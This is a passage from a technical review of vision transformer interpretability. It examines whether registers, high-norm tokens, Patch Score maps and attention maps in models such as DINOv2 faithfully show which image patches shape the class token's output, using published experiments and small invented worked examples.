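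Registers and LaSt-ViT both remove high norms, but only LaSt-ViT moved the peaks towards the object. This fits the view that high norms are a symptom, but doesn't establish that lazy aggregation causes them, because replacing the class token changes the whole training run. Shi and colleagues suggest that DINO doesn't develop high norms because it trains on small local crops. This is plausible, but DINOv2 also trains on such crops and still develops high norms.

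### What one peak leaves out

Point-in-Box resembles an older test, the pointing game, which checks whether the highest point of a saliency map (a map meant to show which pixels matter to a classifier) falls on the labelled object. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) warns that misses can be the most informative cases, because they may show that the classifier uses the background. Similarly, a peak outside the box is an error if someone reads the similarity map as the object's location, but it could accurately show where the class token's content comes from.

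The Point-in-Box test also ignores nearly all of the map, because it uses only the highest point. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a version that divides the total value inside the box by the total over the whole map. Cosine maps would need some adjustment first, because if every patch had a similar value, the score would mostly reflect the size of the box.

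Scoring the whole map can rank models differently from Point-in-Box, which tests only the map's highest point. Shi and colleagues turned Patch Scores into a rough segmentation of VOC 2012 photographs by keeping the patches above each image's mean. A small transformer trained with labels scored 29.5 and a small DINO scored 47.7. In Point-in-Box, the small label-trained transformer from the window experiment scored 50.1 and DINO scored 45.3. The two label-trained models may differ in their training, but DINO's map seems able to outline an object fairly well even when its highest point lies outside the object.

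*Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction* (Su, 2026) reports a similar mismatch across the layers of a small DINO. Early layers had higher Point-in-Box scores than late ones throughout training, but their patch tokens were substantially worse for segmentation. An early token may describe its own patch but lack the information needed to tell a sheep from a dog. Choosing a layer by its Point-in-Box score could therefore yield patch tokens that are worse for segmentation.

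### A reference that patches were not trained to match

None of these models' training objectives requires the class token to be similar to the patches that show an object, so a low Patch Score on the object does not necessarily mean that training failed. In a model trained with labels, the class token only has to let a classifier predict the class.

Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, measured how similar the class token and patch tokens are inside a Large DINOv2. Averaged over 1,000 images and all layers, attention made the class token and the patches more similar. The layer normalization before attention then brought the cosine similarity between the class token and the patches close to zero, while patches stayed similar to each other. In the versions of DINOv2 and DeiT-III without a remedy for high norms, this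 normalization made the similarity clearly negative. A Patch Score therefore depends a good deal on whether it is computed before or after a normalization step.

They also found coordinates that mostly one kind of token uses. In the late layers of a Large DINOv2, one coordinate was large in patch tokens and almost zero in the class token. Such a coordinate can move the peak of the map. Take an invented model with two coordinates, where the class token is (1, 0) and only patches use the second coordinate:

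| Invented patch token | Coordinates | Cosine to the class token |
|---|---|---|
| On the dog | (3, 4) | 0.60 |
| On the wall | (2, 1) | 0.89 |

The dog patch has more of what the class token contains, but the map peaks on the wall because the wall patch has less of the coordinate that only patches use. In this example, no information about the dog has spread to the wall patch. Computing the Patch Score without such coordinates would show how often they move the peak to the wrong patch in real models.

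### Treating class and patch tokens differently

Marouani and colleagues argue that models waste capacity on separating the class token from the patch tokens when both pass through the same weights. They gave each kind of token its own normalization weights in every layer. In a Large DINOv2 model, this raised the average segmentation score over three datasets from 64.5 to 65.6 and added only 0.05% more parameters. Separate query, key and value matrices in the first third of the layers raised the score to 66.6. The model then had 8% more parameters but needed no extra computation, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 85.4% to 85.2%.

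Using separate weights helps whether or not the model has high-norm tokens. On ADE20k, it raised the score from 45.7 to 47.3 without registers and from 45.6 to 47.5 with four registers. Registers alone made almost no difference to this score, so the separate weights must be correcting something other than high-norm tokens.

Su changed attention itself. Ordinary attention gives every token at least a little weight, so some content from the object reaches every background patch. Su replaced the usual formula with entmax-1.5, which can set weights to exactly zero:

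Aᵢ = (max(zᵢ − τ, 0) / 2)²

Here zᵢ is the match between a query and key i, and τ is the value that makes the weights add up to 1. For matches of 2, 1 and 0, ordinary attention gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while entmax-1.5 gives about 0.83, 0.17 and 0. Unlike with windowed attention, any token can still attend to any other, but weak matches contribute nothing.

Su also trained a version with registers and one with separate weights for the class token. All four models are small DINO transformers trained for 200 epochs on ImageNet, so they can be compared directly.

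| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | VOC | ADE20k | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 69.50 | 42.80 | 19.85 | 36.79 |
| Four registers | 70.03 | 44.34 | 19.52 | 36.00 |
| Separate class and patch weights | 70.04 | 46.22 | 20.51 | 36.45 |
| Entmax-1.5 | 70.06 | 48.78 | 21.97 | 37.87 |

Averaged over the three segmentation scores, registers add 0.1 points, separate weights add 1.2, and entmax-1.5 adds 3.1. We would expect registers to help little here, since DINO has no high-norm tokens to remove. Su trained each model only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the 6-point gain on VOC probably isn't. Depth estimation hardly improved.

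Neither paper reports Point-in-Box scores for its modified models, so these gains don't show that the Patch Score map locates the object any better. Separate normalization improved the patch tokens' segmentation results but also moved the class token and the patch tokens further apart. A change that improves patch tokens could therefore leave the Patch Score map unchanged or make it worse.

The benefit of separate weights also depends on the training objective. Marouani and colleagues found smaller gains for a Base DeiT-III, from 25.4 to 26.3 on ADE20k, and none for a Large one. The Large model's VOC score peaked about halfway through training, and most of the early advantage from separate weights disappeared as it fell. They attribute the drop to the lack of a patch-level objective.

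## Whether clean attention maps show what the model used

Unlike the Patch Score, attention weights determine how much the class token takes from each patch, so an attention map should be better evidence of what the model used. Registers also remove the stray peaks from attention maps, which then often look like the object in the photograph.

An attention map can outline an object without showing which patches shaped the output. Suppose the class token gives 90% of its attention to registers and 10% to patches that cover a dog. The map shows only the patches, usually rescaled so that the strongest one is white, so it would look the same if those patches had received all of the attention.

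### Attention maps as segmentation masks

Jiang and colleagues tested how well attention maps match the annotated object regions in 4,276 ImageNet images. They averaged the class token's last-layer attention over the heads and turned each map into a mask separating object from background. The table gives three scores for these maps. Average precision measures how well the attention weights rank object pixels above background pixels, so it doesn't depend on a threshold.

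| Model | Register | Pixel accuracy | Mean overlap | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | None | 87.6 | 38.3 | 80.6 |
| DINOv2 | Test-time | 87.6 | 38.9 | 81.1 |
| DINOv2 | Trained | 91.4 | 33.9 | 79.0 |
| OpenCLIP | None | 76.0 | 34.7 | 79.2 |
| OpenCLIP | Test-time | 74.2 | 40.0 | 82.1 |

With trained registers, DINOv2 has a lower overlap but a higher pixel accuracy. The two measures can disagree because pixel accuracy also rewards a mask for leaving out background, while overlap (the Jaccard similarity) ignores background that the mask correctly leaves out. Take an invented image of 256 patches, 40 of them on the object:

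| Invented mask | Object patches marked | Background patches marked | Overlap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 30 | 30 | 43% | 84% |
| Narrow | 14 | 0 | 35% | 90% |

The narrow mask misses most of the object but has fewer errors in total. Trained registers may have narrowed DINOv2's masks. For OpenCLIP, the test-time register raised the overlap and lowered the accuracy, which would be consistent with broader masks. Comparing mask sizes would show whether either guess is right.

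The maps' quality seems to have changed little in DINOv2, judging by average precision. It rose by 0.5 points with the test-time register and was 1.6 points lower with trained registers, though the lower score could come from the separate training run. OpenCLIP gained 2.9 points, the clearest improvement in the table.

It is also unclear what the overlap score measures. Jiang and colleagues call it "mean IOU", which often refers to the average of the overlaps for object and background. That average can't be lower than half the pixel accuracy. For DINOv2 with trained registers, half the pixel accuracy is 45.7, so the score of 33.9 must be something else.

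Computing the overlap for the object alone, over the pixels of all images together, doesn't fit the scores either. The two scores for DINOv2 with trained registers would require objects to cover at most 13% of the pixels, but those for OpenCLIP with a test-time register would require at least 17% on the same images. Perhaps Jiang and colleagues averaged the overlap over images, which would give small objects as much influence as large ones.

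### How much of the output comes from the patches

Even a perfect mask would leave open how much the model relied on the patches it covers. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested this directly. They use the term "patch integration assumption" for the common view that the class token's output is a weighted average of patch features, with the attention map showing the weights. In a model with registers, they write the result of the last attention step as

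o = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

where the first sum runs over patches and the second over registers. An attention map shows the weights in the first sum only.

They first measured how the class token divides its attention in DINOv2 models with registers, using photographs from COCO. The small and base models attended mainly to patches, while the large and giant models attended more strongly to registers. In the giant model, the class token attended mainly to patches for some images and gave them almost no attention for others.

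A large attention weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution, because the value vector may be short. Lappe and Giese therefore computed the class token's output twice more, once with the weights on all registers set to zero and once with the weights on all patches set to zero. They compared each result with the full output using centered kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA(X, Y) = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) / √(tr(XXᵀXXᵀ) · tr(YYᵀYYᵀ))

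Each row of X is the full output for one image, and each row of Y is the output from patches or registers alone, with the average over images subtracted from both. XXᵀ and YYᵀ are tables of dot products between all pairs of images. CKA is 1 if one table is a positive multiple of the other, and close to 0 if they have little in common.

For the small and base models, the patch-only output matched the full output almost perfectly. The match became much worse as the models grew, and in the giant model the register-only output was closer to the full output than the patch-only output was. The same pattern appeared on ImageNet images.

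In a second test, Lappe and Giese trained a classifier on the full output for one image from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then tested it on the patch-only output for other images. The classifier did poorly for the Large and giant models.

Lappe and Giese also show an example in which the giant model's attention map looks clean, but the patch-only output has a cosine similarity of −0.0092 to the full output. This mismatch is more extreme than it may seem, because the patches' contribution is part of the full output. If the contributions of patches and registers had equal lengths and were at right angles, each would have a cosine of 0.71 to their sum. A value near zero means the registers' contribution was far longer, or partly cancelled the patches' contribution. They note that not all images show such a large mismatch.

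### Whether the registers contribute image content

These tests show that the registers strongly affect the output of the bigger models, but the effect need not come from information about the image. If the registers added the same vector to the output for every image, a classifier trained on the full output might fail once that vector was removed, even though the vector contained no information about any image.

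CKA avoids this problem by subtracting the average. But in the giant model, the attention to registers varies between images, so even a constant register vector would make a varying contribution. For example, if a register value of length 100 received between 30% and 90% of the attention, its contribution would range from 30 to 90 along a single direction. If the patches' contributions differed between images by only about 5, the registers would dominate the CKA score even though their content never changed.

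Lappe and Giese argue that the registers contain information about the image. In the giant model's second-to-last layer, the register with the largest norm had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, but a few very large coordinates cause this similarity. Layer normalization scales them down before the last attention step, so differences in the remaining coordinates can still affect the result. As with the nearly parallel high-norm patch tokens, this shows that the information could be there, but it doesn't show that the class token uses it.

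A better test is to replace the registers with other plausible vectors. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* did this after every layer from the second onwards. The table shows the results for the small DINOv2 with four registers. The last column gives the average cosine similarity between the patch tokens of the modified and unmodified models.

| Registers replaced with | ImageNet accuracy (%) | VOC segmentation | Patch similarity |
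|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unmodified) | 67.3 | 71.3 | 1.000 |
| Zeros | 48.4 | 61.7 | 0.605 |
| Averages over 5,000 images | 67.0 | 71.6 | 0.959 |
| Noise with the same mean and variance | 67.0 | 71.5 | 0.955 |
| Registers from other images | 67.8 | 71.2 | 0.952 |

Only the zeros hurt performance much. The model needs vectors that resemble registers, but for these tasks they don't have to be computed from the current image. The Base model and two DINOv3 models gave the same result.

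Lappe and Giese found that patches alone reproduce the output of the small and base DINOv2 models, so their results for those two do not conflict with those of Sun and colleagues. The giant model is harder to explain, because Sun and colleagues found that fixing its registers at their average values hardly changed its accuracy. They got the same result for masked autoencoders that had kept one unused extra token from training, where accuracy stayed at 82.6% for the base model, 85.5% for the large and 86.7% for the huge.

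Both results for the giant model could be right if its registers mostly add a vector with a fixed direction and varying magnitude. The patches would then supply most of what distinguishes one image from another, and the attention map would still be a reasonable guide to that part of the output.

Alternatively, the giant model may normally take image content from the registers but be able to get it elsewhere when the registers are held at fixed values from an early layer on. In that case, the attention map leaves out much of the content the intact model used.

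Some evidence suggests that registers and the class token can hold much the same information. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained a classifier on the Large DINOv2's average patch token and its registers, and it scored 86.58%. Using the class token instead of the registers gave 86.62%. The average patch token may account for most of both scores, so a classifier trained on that token alone would be a useful comparison. *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation* (2025) argues that registers also hold useful information that the class token lacks.

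Swapping the registers of two photographs in only the last layer of the giant model would help decide between the two explanations. The patches and the class token would already have passed through all the earlier layers normally. If giving a dog photograph the registers from a cat photograph moves its output towards the cat photograph's output, the class token must be taking image content from the registers.

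### The class token as its own register

Removing the registers wouldn't necessarily make the attention map a full account of the output, since the class token can also store information from one layer to the next. In a model without registers, its vector after the last attention step is

c′ = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ + a_c v_c + c

where c is the class token from the previous layer. The first sum again runs over the patches, and a_c and v_c are the class token's attention to itself and its own value. The last term arrives through the residual connection, so it has no attention weight and can't appear in any attention map.

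Lappe and Giese compared the length of the patches' contribution with that of c in the original DINOv2 models. Both contributed substantially in the three smaller models, but c was much longer in the giant model. The giant model's class token also approached its final direction gradually over the layers, whereas in the smaller models it changed sharply at the last layer. This suggests that the giant model's class token is nearly finished before the last attention step.

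A long vector can still be mostly the same across images, so its length alone is weak evidence. However, CKA supports the conclusion. In the larger models, the patches' contribution again failed to reproduce the pattern of similarities between images, even though these patches include the high-norm tokens, which hold information about the whole image.

The class token may also serve as a register for the patches. In the small DINOv2 without registers, "Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence" replaced the class token with zeros after nearly every layer, and the segmentation score fell from 70.8 to 33.7. With registers present, the same replacement lowered the score only from 71.3 to 70.7. But the use of zeros may have caused most of the larger drop, as it did when registers were replaced. The paper reports results for an average class token only on classification, which needs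 the token's image-specific content. Repeating the segmentation test with the average token would show whether the patches need that content too.

Lappe and Giese suspect that the larger models have more capacity than they need and so can finish the image-level task before the last layer. They recommend building models without registers and without a class token in the hidden layers. To prevent high-norm patches, they recommend training patch tokens to resemble their neighbours. They didn't train such a model, and they leave open whether it would classify images just as well.

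Such a model would make it easier to trace the output to patch tokens, but the tokens would still have exchanged information in all the earlier layers. A large last-layer weight on a patch of grass might mean that the grass mattered, or that its token contained information about a nearby dog. Finding out which parts of the image mattered would require a further test, such as changing the patch's pixels and measuring how the output changes.

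### Deleting features from registers and high-norm tokens

Varma and colleagues intervened on registers in another way, by deleting individual features. They took tokens from layer 8 of two small DINOv2 models and trained one sparse autoencoder on the registers of the first model and another on the high-norm patch tokens of the second, which has no registers. A sparse autoencoder converts a token x into a list of feature activations f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the token from the list:

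f = ReLU(W₁(x − b₁) + b₂)

x̂ = W₂f + b₁

The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors b₁ and b₂ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The autoencoders in the experiment have six active features per token.

Varma and colleagues set a token's five most active features to zero and ran the rest of the model with the rebuilt token. They measured how much the cosine similarity to the model's normal representations fell. The table also shows the results of deleting the five least active features. The two controls use autoencoders trained on all of a model's tokens.

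| Features deleted from | Five most active | Five least active |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | 48.17% | 47.05% |
| High-norm patch tokens | 0.31% | 0.28% |
| All tokens, model without registers | 0.65% | 0.30% |
| All tokens, model with registers | 7.86% | 7.39% |

They conclude that register features are about 150 times as important for a stable representation as features from high-norm patch tokens. This ratio is hard to trust. The small DINOv2 has no separate group of high-norm tokens at its output, so the second row may describe mostly ordinary patches. The rows also come from different models, and in the controls the model with registers was already about 12 times as sensitive as the one without.

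The damage also hardly depended on which register features they deleted. If the five least active features come from the six active ones, the two deleted sets share at least four features, so we would expect similar results. If they come from the inactive features, setting them to zero changes nothing, and the drop must come from replacing the register with its rebuilt version.

The rebuilding is a serious concern in either case, because tokens rebuilt by the two specialized autoencoders had a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 to the originals. The obvious control is to insert the rebuilt registers without deleting any features. If similarity still falls by nearly half, the experiment provides little evidence about the features.

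Varma and colleagues give a different explanation for the similar drops. They replaced whole registers with averages, one after another. The first replacement lowered the similarity by only about 0.01, but the second lowered it by about 0.50. The same five features then became the most active, whatever the image showed. They infer that the registers absorb a computational load and that the system fails once too few are working.

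This result is hard to reconcile with the replacement table above, where replacing all four registers with averages left the patch similarity at 0.959 in the same small model. The much larger drop here looks more like the effect of replacing them with zeros. The two experiments may have used different averages or inserted them at different layers. For example, a single average over all four registers might be a poor substitute for each of them. Running both procedures with the same averages would probably resolve the discrepancy.

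Varma and colleagues also found that register features correspond to more meaningful visual concepts than features from high-norm tokens, which mostly relate to texture and background. To label a feature, they had a vision-language model describe the nine image patches that activated it most strongly. Registers have no image patch, so these labels describe what the features respond to in patch tokens and may not match what the registers contain. The deletion results are therefore stronger evidence that patch tokens depend on registers being in a normal state than that registers supply patch tokens with concepts.

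### Attention that leaves the map

In a model without registers, a bright peak on a blank wall shows that the class token attended to something other than the object. In a model with a register, whether trained or added at test time, much of that attention can go to the register, which has no cell in the map. The map can therefore look clean even if the class token attends to the object's patches no more than before.

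The amount of attention omitted by leaving the registers out of a map depends on the model. The registers receive 17.9% of the class token's last-layer attention in the small DINOv2 model and 25.6% in the base model. Patches alone nearly reproduce the output of the last attention step in these two models, so the omission probably matters little there. In the giant model, the registers' share varies too much between images for an average to be very useful.

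Reporting the registers' share of attention next to each map would take almost no extra work, because the model has already computed the weights. Reporting the lengths of the contributions from patches, registers and the previous class token would be better still, since attention weights don't account for the length of the value vectors and the residual connection has no attention weight. Without these numbers, a bright dog in the giant model's map shows only that the dog received most of the attention that went to patches, and the patches may have received very little.
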